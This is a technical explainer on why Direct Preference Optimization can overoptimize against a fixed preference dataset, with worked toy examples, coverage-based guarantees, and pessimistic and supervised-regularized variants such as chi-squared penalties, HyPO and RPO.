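# Pessimistic and supervised-regularized preference objectives against overoptimization

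## What goes wrong when a language model is trained on a fixed set of preferences?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the judgements and then train the language model to score well under it. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. A well-known weakness of DPO is that the model's responses can get worse as training goes on, sometimes becoming worse than the starting model's. Several groups have modified the DPO loss to prevent this, and some have proved that their versions work under stated assumptions.

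### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning. This is the reference model, π_ref. The letter π stands for a policy, here a language model that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x.

Each item of preference data holds a prompt, the response a rater chose (y⁺) and the one the rater rejected (y⁻). In the textbook setting, the reference model wrote both responses, but this often isn't true in practice. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4 (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). Either way, the dataset is fixed, and nobody rates the new responses that the model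 learns to produce during training.

To turn choices into numbers, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that response a beats response b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning. Only differences matter: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. RLHF fits r by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the average of

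−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

over the dataset. It then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses drawn from π. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) under π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of drift, so a large β keeps the policy close to home. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarization task.

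This maximization has an exact solution, and DPO rests on it. Put both terms under one expectation, so that the objective reads E[ r − β log(π/π_ref) ]. Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference model:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The policy π appears only in the KL term, which is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_r. So π_r is the best policy for the reward r.

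Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Replacing r in the reward-fitting loss therefore leaves a loss that depends on nothing but the policy and the reference model:

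L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ),

averaged over the dataset. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward, which matches the reward that the policy stands for up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks the wrong way round.

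### Overoptimization

The derivation is sound if r is the true reward. But a reward fitted to a finite dataset is only an estimate, and a policy trained against it tends to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score under the smaller model kept rising. Overoptimization is this fall in true quality while the reward being optimized, explicit or implicit, keeps rising.

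DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was initially unclear whether it would also overoptimize. The original DPO paper noted a slight late decline in one of its dialogue experiments and raised the possibility that this was overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO does overoptimize, at least in models of modest size. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's own summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. With a small β, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1B model degraded almost immediately and the 6.9B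 model held up better, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in much larger models. GPT-4's judgments are also only a proxy for true quality, though they are independent of the loss being optimized.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes overoptimization as a counterfactual problem, in which the dataset contains no information about how raters would have judged responses that are missing from it. The fitted reward can be wrong about exactly those responses, and training can move the policy towards them. This differs from overfitting, where a model learns the noise in its training examples and fresh examples of the same kind expose the error. Held-out comparisons give little warning of overoptimization, because they come from the same source as the training data and have the same gaps. Barla and colleagues accordingly call validation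 loss an unreliable signal for when to stop training. In the Pythia experiments, both the DPO loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses had little relation to a model's win rate.

### Three responses and one comparison

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, devised an example of the problem small enough to solve by hand. The version below comes from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). It has one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beats b.

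Since the reference model treats a and b alike, its probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes

log( 1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β ).

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when π(b) = 0, whatever π(a) is, so long as it is above zero. Response c appears nowhere in the formula. All of the last three policies in this table are therefore perfect solutions:

| Policy | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Average true reward |
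|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| DPO minimizer, best case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DPO minimizer given by Liu and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO minimizer, near the worst case | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the policy puts half its probability on c, the worst response, and is worse than the model it started from. Its implicit reward is β log 4.5 higher for c than for a, or about 0.15 when β is 0.1, although c's true reward is one point lower than a's.

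Changing β does not help, because the condition π(b) = 0 does not depend on it. More comparisons between a and b would fix the overfitting but would not rule out bad policies. If raters compared the two a million times, a would win about 62% of the time, as its half-point lead implies, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss would be smallest when π(a) is about 148 times π(b). The fitted gap between a and b would then be correct. But the policies (0.993, 0.007, 0.000) and (0.0993, 0.0007, 0.9000) both satisfy this condition, and their average true rewards are about 1 and 0.1, respectively. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the loss supplying only one equation for two unknown probabilities, which lets both shrink together without increasing the loss.

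The same problem can occur in larger datasets. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved this for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair, with a separate parameter for every response. Any policy that gives the rejected responses zero probability and each chosen response some probability, however small, minimizes the DPO loss. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that no rater ever saw. In their analysis, β can slow convergence to such a policy but cannot prevent it.

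The loss allows bad solutions, but an optimizer need not reach one. In the simplest setup for the three-response case, each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Every DPO gradient step then raises the score of a, lowers the score of b by the same amount and leaves the score of c unchanged, so training moves toward the best case in the table.

Real language models compute the scores of all responses from shared parameters, so training that changes one response's score also changes others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens with one-word answers. The model represents the prompt as a vector and scores each candidate word by how well the word's own vector lines up with it. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If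 the two words are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the remainder may point towards some third word. Training OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a toy experiment by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, a small recurrent network trained on one comparison between two sequences of actions also moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

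### The falling likelihood of chosen responses

The "No" and "Never" result is an extreme case of a pattern many groups have seen in ordinary DPO runs. The gap between chosen and rejected responses widens as intended, but both become less likely, so probability must be moving to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data too.

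A fall in the likelihood of the chosen response is a reason to look closer, but its effect on quality depends on which responses gain probability. A shift to equally good responses, such as the same answer in other words, does no harm, while a shift to responses of opposite meaning can do serious damage. In one experiment by Razin and colleagues, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

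The likelihood of the chosen responses will probably fall somewhat even when training goes well. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble its typical output. Any move away from the reference model then lowers their likelihood on average. Rafailov and colleagues make this argument in the 2024 study. They also found that as the likelihood fell further, win rates first improved and only later declined.

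The change in a response's total log-likelihood can also be misleading because a few tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces at each step) dominate it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured the change for each token. After DPO training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-likelihoods had moved by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the largest drop in a response was typically around 10, which makes that token about 22,000 times less likely. A few such drops can greatly lower the likelihood of a long response even while the model's writing improves.

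A rise in the chosen response's probability can also be mistaken for progress. In the three-response example, the policy that puts half its probability on c raises the chosen response's probability from 0.45 to 0.5, but the average true reward falls from 0.675 to 0.5.

Researchers have proposed four kinds of change to the DPO loss. DPO+SFT adds a supervised term that keeps chosen or baseline responses likely. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) adds a term that biases the fitted reward downwards. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) penalizes drift more strongly. cDPO and rDPO smooth the labels, treating each human choice as possibly mistaken. The first three aim at pessimism, which means judging a policy by the worst reward function that the data still allow, while label smoothing targets errors in the comparisons.

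## Why is a KL penalty not enough, and what would a guarantee promise?

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner must choose actions using only previously collected data. The learner can't try an action to check its estimate of that action's value. DPO has the same restriction, with responses in place of actions.

### Pessimism in offline learning

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate the problem with a learner that has some noisy scores for each of several actions and estimates each action's value by its average score. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, an estimate from one score is typically off by about 1, and an average of 100 scores by about 0.1. A learner that picks the action with the highest average will therefore often pick one with very few scores that happened to be high.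 Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the choice of action depends on the same errors that make the action look good.

Their remedy is to subtract a margin of error from each estimate before choosing. Let r̂(a) be the estimated reward of action a, and let Γ(a) be a margin wide enough that the true reward r(a) almost certainly lies within Γ(a) of the estimate. The learner picks the action â with the highest value of r̂ − Γ. For any other action a*,

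r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first and last steps follow from the margin of error, and the middle step follows from the choice of â. So the learner loses at most 2Γ(a*) compared with a*, however wrong its estimates of the other actions are, and it needs good data only on a*. Jin and colleagues proved a similar bound for sequences of decisions. They also showed that no method can do much better in the worst case on problems with a certain linear structure.

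*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies pessimism to human preferences. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, such as the values in a language model's last hidden layer, so that only the weights are unknown. Maximum likelihood gives a best estimate of the weights, and a region around that estimate contains the true weights with high probability. The region is wider in directions where the compared responses rarely differed. The pessimistic method scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any weights in the region imply, then picks the policy with the highest score.

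Zhu and colleagues also constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a learner that fits the reward and then maximizes it loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons it has. A pessimistic learner's loss on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

This method is hard to apply to a neural network because there is no practical way to search through all the reward functions that fit the data. As a substitute, Zhu and colleagues pointed to the penalties that developers already used to keep a policy close to its starting point, and saw their analysis as a theoretical reason to use them. If they were right, the KL penalty in RLHF and DPO would already supply some pessimism, but later work found that it supplies too little.

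### Two kinds of coverage guarantee

How much a learner can know about a policy depends on how often the dataset contains the responses that the policy favours. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient,

C^π = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more likely each response is under π than under the reference model. This assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. The coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself and higher for every other policy. A policy that always gives one particular response has a coefficient of 1/p, where p is that response's probability under π_ref. If p is one half the coefficient is 2, and if p is one in a million the coefficient is a million. Some papers use the largest ratio in place of the average, which gives an equal or higher number.

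A guarantee based on single-policy concentrability says that for any comparison policy π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × √(C^π* / n),

where J is a policy's average true reward and π̂ is the trained policy. The constant depends on the range of the rewards and the size of the policy class, but not on how well the data cover other policies. Setting π* = π_ref, where C is 1, shows that with enough data training can't leave the model much worse than it was at the start. The guarantee also means that the trained model nearly matches the best policy that the data cover well. It says little about excellent responses that are very rare in the data, since the bound for a policy that favours them is too loose to be useful.

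An all-policy guarantee replaces C^π* with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. If the class includes a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response, the bound becomes informative only with well over a million comparisons, even when the aim is just to match the reference model. Methods without pessimism, including a greedy learner that maximizes the fitted reward with no penalty, typically have this weaker kind of guarantee.

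### Four responses and an unlucky fit

Huang and colleagues show how DPO can fail to match even a well-covered response. In their example, one prompt has four responses. One is common and fairly good (the covered response), one is common but worthless, and two are rare. The learner is given two reward functions, one of which is correct. Both assign 0.5 to the covered response and 0 to the worthless one. They differ only in which rare response is worth 1 and which is worth 0.

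Each rare response has probability 1/(2n), so the dataset may contain neither. With n = 10 comparisons, that happens about 12% of the time. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may select the wrong one. The table shows what DPO does with the wrong one when β is 0.1.

| Response | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
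| Covered | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Rare and good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.937 |
| Worthless | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The last column comes from the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales. The factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for the bad response and e⁵, or about 148, for the covered response. DPO's policy gets an average true reward of 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model and 0.5 for always giving the covered response. Both responses in the dataset also become less likely, which is another case of likelihood displacement.

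A pessimistic learner would do much better. Always giving the covered response earns 0.5 under either reward function, and no policy is guaranteed to earn more.

In this symmetric example, DPO does as well on average as the covered response. If a coin flip broke the tie between the reward functions, DPO would earn 0.97 half the time and 0.03 the other half, which averages to the 0.50 that the covered response earns. The case for pessimism is stronger when there are many rare responses and most of them are poor, because training then tends to find the one whose fitted reward is most overestimated. This is the spurious correlation that Jin and colleagues described.

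### Why a larger β does not solve the problem

Increasing β increases the penalty for moving probability to the bad response, but also for moving it away from the worthless one. The next table shows the average true reward for several values of β, first with the wrong reward function and then with the right one.

| β | Probability of the bad response, wrong fit | True reward, wrong fit | True reward, right fit |
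|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With the wrong fit, the true reward peaks at about 0.34 when β is roughly 0.55, then falls back towards the reference model's 0.30 as β increases. No value of β brings it close to 0.5. The last column shows that caution lowers the true reward even when the fitted reward is exactly right, an effect Huang and colleagues call bias. At β = 1, DPO reaches only 0.39 because the penalty keeps so much probability on the worthless response.

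A larger dataset makes this example easier, because the bad response outweighs the covered one only when β is below 1/(2 log n), and that threshold falls as n grows. With 10,000 comparisons and rare responses of probability 0.00005 each, setting β to about 0.11 gives DPO a true reward of 0.49 even with the wrong fit, so a well-chosen β would mostly avoid the problem in this example.

But the same β also has to work for other prompts. Suppose two equally common responses differ in reward by exactly β. Even with a perfect reward function, the best KL-regularized policy gives the worse response 27% of the time and loses 0.27β in reward on average. β can't shrink faster than about 1/log n if it is to be safe on prompts like the one with four responses, so in the worst case this loss can't shrink faster than that either. A single-policy guarantee requires the loss to shrink much faster, like 1/√n.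 Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend DPO's failure to every choice of β.

### KL divergence grows too slowly

A KL penalty can fail because it is too small relative to the possible error in the fitted reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the penalty has weight β, the best KL-regularized policy can make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. A response that the reference model would almost never give can therefore become the usual answer if its fitted reward is high enough.

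The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. If a policy always gives a response that has probability p under the reference model, its coverage coefficient is 1/p and its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/p). Lowering p from 0.05 to one in a million raises the coverage coefficient from 20 to 1,000,000, but raises the KL divergence only from 3.0 to 13.8. The rarer response is 50,000 times harder to learn about, but at β = 0.1 choosing it adds only about 1.1 to the penalty.

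The coverage coefficient is the right measure of the risk because it limits how far errors in the fitted reward can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error in the fitted reward for response y, and let ε² be the average of e(y)² under the reference model. Training on enough comparisons makes ε² small. The average size of the error under a new policy π is

Σ π(y)·|e(y)| = Σ [ π(y)/√π_ref(y) ] · [ √π_ref(y)·|e(y)| ] ≤ √(C^π · ε²),

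where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Huang and colleagues prove a version of this for differences between two responses' rewards, which are all that comparisons can reveal. They state it in terms of the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance between policies that equals (C^π − 1)/2. That is why they replace most of the work of the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty in χPO.

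In the four-response example, ε² is 0.1 when the fit is wrong. For the policy that always gives the covered response, the bound on the error is 0.45. For DPO's policy at β = 0.1, C^π is about 17.5 and the bound is 1.3, which is more than the range of possible rewards, so the fitted reward can't be relied on to evaluate that policy. But the KL penalty on the policy is only 0.26, less than half of the 0.67 it gains in fitted reward.

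### DPO and online methods

In online RLHF, the model generates new responses during training, so developers can measure the KL divergence on them. The DPO loss uses only the responses in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two approaches need different kinds of coverage.

If DPO's implicit reward is accurate on average for responses from the reference model, and the reference model covers every response reasonably well, then DPO's policy is close to the best KL-regularized policy. Without such coverage, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite. The proof uses three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference model. If DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are too low by any amount, then their probabilities are too low as well, and the remaining probability goes to the third.

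Online RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores are bounded. With scores between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. The reference model then has to cover only the policies within that bound. Song and colleagues proved a performance guarantee under this weaker condition.

The infinite divergence can't literally occur in an ordinary language model, which gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The weaker condition can also be quite demanding. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, and a policy can stay within it while always giving a response that the reference model would produce twice in a billion attempts. Online RLHF would do no better in the four-response example, because with the wrong reward function it would have the same optimal policy as DPO. Song and colleagues themselves conjectured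 that ordinary RLHF can't achieve a useful single-policy guarantee, because a small KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios.

These results led to a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty measured on unlabeled responses that the model generates during training. When a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was 49, while DPO's was 69. HyPO also drifted less from the reference model over five passes through the data, but that longer run measured only drift, so it doesn't show whether quality held up.

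Song and colleagues also gave an example in which moving away from the data is correct. Three responses have features that lie along a line, the reward is linear in those features, and the best response is missing from the dataset. DPO can learn from the other two which direction is better and correctly move probability to the missing response, while both responses in the data become less likely. A method that penalized every unseen response would miss this improvement. The pessimism of Zhu and colleagues would not necessarily miss it, because they measure coverage by features rather than by individual responses. Comparisons between responses that differ in the relevant features can provide information about a response that no rater has seen.

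### When the KL penalty is part of the goal

The guarantees above concern true reward, and the KL penalty is only a means of getting it. Another line of theory makes the penalty part of the goal and compares policies by J(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). This makes sense if drifting from the reference model is undesirable in itself. The best policy under this goal is never deterministic and can't be arbitrarily far from the reference model.

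The regularized goal can take fewer samples to reach. Getting within ε of the best achievable true reward generally takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) showed that 1/ε scaling can be enough for the regularized goal, so a tenfold gain in accuracy takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. That result relied on broad coverage by the reference model.

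Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, obtained the faster rate under single-policy concentrability. They kept the KL penalty but added pessimism by subtracting a margin of error from the fitted reward before computing the policy. They showed that the learner's loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error in the reward under some policy between the learned one and the best one. If the estimated reward is never above the true one, this average is no larger than the average under the best policy, so the data only need to cover the best policy. If the errors can go either way, the data must also cover the intermediate policy. They also proved that some dependence on how well the data cover the best policy is unavoidable.

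Zhao and colleagues found that the learner needs neither explicit pessimism nor any coverage condition under a class of stronger penalties that includes the chi-squared divergence. This is because such a penalty keeps both the learned policy and the best regularized policy close to the reference model. In their simulations with small decision problems, coverage affected the learner's loss under the KL goal but had little effect under the chi-squared goal, as the theory predicts. Each loss is measured against that penalty's own goal, so these results don't mean that a learner can find the responses with the highest true reward without data on them.

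Under the KL goal, a learner can even do without pessimism, but the guarantee is weak when β is small. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a learner can fit a reward to comparisons, use it without a pessimistic adjustment, and still need a number of comparisons proportional to only 1/ε. The proof uses the same exp(R/β) limit on probability ratios that causes trouble in the four-response example. Because the limit is finite, data that cover the reference model well also cover every candidate policy to some extent. But the number of comparisons in their theorem includes the factor (6/β)·exp(2/β + 1), for rewards between 0 and 1. This factor is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. Their simulations used β = 1 and compared online methods, so they don't show how an offline learner would perform with the small values of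 β that are common in DPO.

In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) worked out almost exactly how much data the pessimistic approach needs when there are S prompts and A possible responses. With a strong penalty, the loss is about SAC/(βn), where C is the largest probability ratio between the best regularized policy and the reference model. Once β falls below about √(SAC/n), the loss is about √(SAC/n) and the advantage of the regularized goal disappears. The loss then shrinks with n at the same rate that they credit to Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) for ordinary reward maximization. Ji and colleagues' analysis learns about each response separately from direct ratings, so for a language model A would be the number of possible texts. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization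 under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also used pessimism and reached the faster 1/n rate for a KL penalty with the two policies in the opposite order.

So a KL penalty can be part of a method with a strong guarantee if the method is also pessimistic about the reward or has an enormous amount of data. Plain DPO has no such pessimism, and in the four-response example it does poorly even on the regularized goal. At β = 0.1, its policy under the wrong fit scores −0.23 on that goal, compared with 0.30 for the reference model and 0.71 for the best policy. A larger β makes the regularized goal easier to reach, but the best policy under that goal then earns less true reward. At β = 1, it earns 0.39, less than the 0.5 from always giving the covered response.

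## Does adding a supervised term to DPO make it pessimistic?

Developers had tried adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO before anyone had a theory of why it should prevent overoptimization. Liu and colleagues supplied one, starting from a pessimistic objective that would be hard to optimize for a language model. They showed that under certain conditions, including convexity, this objective reduces to the DPO loss plus a term that keeps a set of baseline responses likely. They called the result Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). Huang and colleagues proved that without convexity, the supervised term can fail to add any pessimism.

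### Deriving the supervised term

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues needs a sharp boundary between plausible and implausible reward functions. Liu and colleagues replace the boundary with a penalty for fitting the data badly. Let L(r) be the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function r, averaged over the n comparisons. The score of a policy π is

min over r of { η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) + L(r) },

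and the method returns the policy with the highest score. The number η sets the degree of pessimism. If it is tiny, L(r) dominates, and only reward functions that fit the comparisons almost perfectly can determine the score. A larger η also lets in reward functions that fit somewhat worse but rate the policy lower.

The term E_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline policy. Without it, reducing every reward equally would lower the minimum without worsening the fit. The baseline can be the distribution of responses that raters chose, which Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, or the reference model's output. The theory requires the comparisons to cover the baseline.

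Finding the best policy is a max-min problem, which involves finding the worst reward function for each policy and then picking the policy whose worst case is best. For a language model, this would mean searching for a new worst-case reward model each time the policy changed. Liu and colleagues avoid this search by reversing the order, taking the maximum over policies for each reward function and then the minimum over reward functions.

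The inner problem then has a known solution. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_r, and the maximum of E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is β log Z_r, averaged over prompts. What remains is a minimization over r alone:

min over r of { η · E_base[ β log Z_r(x) − r(x, y) ] + L(r) }.

The last step is the substitution that produced DPO. Writing r as β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r makes the two log Z_r terms cancel. The bracket becomes −β log π_r(y|x) plus β log π_ref(y|x), and the second part doesn't depend on r, so it can be dropped. L(r) turns into the DPO loss. The objective for the policy is therefore

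L_RPO = L_DPO + ηβ · E_base[ −log π(y|x) ].

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on baseline responses. A reward function that gives some response an extremely high reward also has a large Z_r, and its best policy moves most of the probability to that response and away from the baseline. Penalizing low baseline probability therefore also penalizes reward functions under which some policy would do far better than the baseline, which links the term to pessimism. With chosen responses as the baseline, the term takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already needs their log-probabilities.

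### What the extra term does in training

With chosen responses as the baseline, each comparison moves the model's parameters in the direction

(w + η) · ∇log π(y⁺|x) − w · ∇log π(y⁻|x),

where w is the weight that DPO gives the pair: σ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen response's. Plain DPO has η = 0, so the two pushes have equal weight. Liu and colleagues point out that β changes only the size of the step for each pair, while η changes its direction.

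They set η to 0.005, so at the start of training, when w is 0.5, the upward push on the chosen response is only 1% stronger than the downward push on the rejected one. It becomes twice as strong once w falls to 0.005, which happens when the chosen response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by about 5.3. The supervised term therefore matters most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

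In the three-response example, the RPO loss is

log( 1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β ) − ηβ log π(a).

Under plain DPO, c could have almost any probability, but the second term prevents this. Both terms are zero only when π(a) = 1, so for any positive η the only minimizer always gives response a and has an average true reward of 1.

Plain imitation of the chosen response would produce the same policy, so this result is less impressive than it looks. It also depends on the rater having chosen a. With a half-point lead, a loses a single comparison 38% of the time. If b had won, RPO would always respond with b and earn 0.5, less than the reference model's 0.675.

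With a million comparisons between a and b, sampling noise is negligible, but the supervised term still helps. Plain DPO would still leave π(c) undetermined, while RPO drives it to zero for any positive η, because c is never a chosen response. At β = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a is 137 times as likely as b, compared with 148 times under plain DPO, and the average true reward is above 0.99. A large η lowers the average true reward, because the term then pulls the policy towards imitating all the chosen responses, 38% of which are b. At η = 1, a has a probability of only 0.72 and the average true reward falls to 0.86.

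The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the reference model and there is one comparison, the minimizer leaves c at exactly its reference probability of 0.1. As η approaches zero, π(a) and the average true reward both approach 0.9. This version still prevents probability from moving to c, but the trained model gives that worthless answer as often as the reference model does.

### The guarantee for the max-min policy

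Liu and colleagues prove their main guarantee, Theorem 5.3, for the original max-min policy, before the max and min are swapped. They assume that the true reward r* belongs to the class of candidate reward functions and that every candidate's rewards lie between 0 and R.

They measure coverage differently from the coefficient C^π. For a candidate r, let e_r be its error in the difference between two responses' rewards:

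e_r(y, y′) = ( r*(y) − r*(y′) ) − ( r(y) − r(y′) ).

Their coefficient for a comparison policy π* is

C = max over r of E[ e_r ] / √( E_data[ e_r² ] ),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, y comes from π* and y′ from the baseline; in the denominator, both come from pairs in the dataset. A large C means that some candidate reward function could badly underrate π* while fitting the data well.

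This definition doesn't require the reference model to have written the responses in the dataset. It counts only errors that a candidate reward function can make, so a policy that favours an unseen response can still be well covered, as in Song and colleagues' example of three responses along a line. C is zero when π* is the baseline, so the theorem always applies to the baseline.

The theorem sets β to 1/√n and η to a value that also shrinks like 1/√n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

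J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n).

Here ι is the square root of log(M/δ), and M is the number of reward functions needed to closely approximate every member of the class. This is a single-policy guarantee because the bound depends on coverage of only one policy, π*.

The proof compares two effects of a wrong reward function. Let Δ be the root-mean-square value of e_r on the data. A candidate r can underrate π*, relative to the baseline, by at most C · Δ. But the same error makes r fit the comparisons worse, which raises its penalty by about (2κ²/η) · Δ², where κ = 1/(1 + e^R)². The underrating minus the added penalty is at most C²η/(8κ²). Sampling noise in the comparisons adds a term proportional to 1/(ηn). A smaller η reduces the C²η/(8κ²) term but increases the noise term, and taking η proportional to 1/√n balances them. The bound grows with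 C² because this η doesn't depend on C. If the developer knew C and tuned η to it, the bound would grow with C instead.

The factor of (1 + e^R)² comes from the shape of the logistic function. A response that leads by 4 points wins 98.2% of comparisons and one that leads by 5 wins 99.3%, so it takes many comparisons to tell such leads apart. With two candidate reward functions, C = 1, δ = 0.05 and the KL term ignored, the bound falls below the largest possible loss after about a thousand comparisons when R = 1, but only after about 110 million when R = 5. Much of this increase comes from the proof's use of a loose lower bound on the slope of the logistic function. Using the exact minimum slope would replace (1 + e^R)² with roughly e^R + 2 and reduce the 110 million to about 5,000. Some exponential dependence on R would remain. Huang and colleagues' guarantee also has this dependence, and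 they regard it as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

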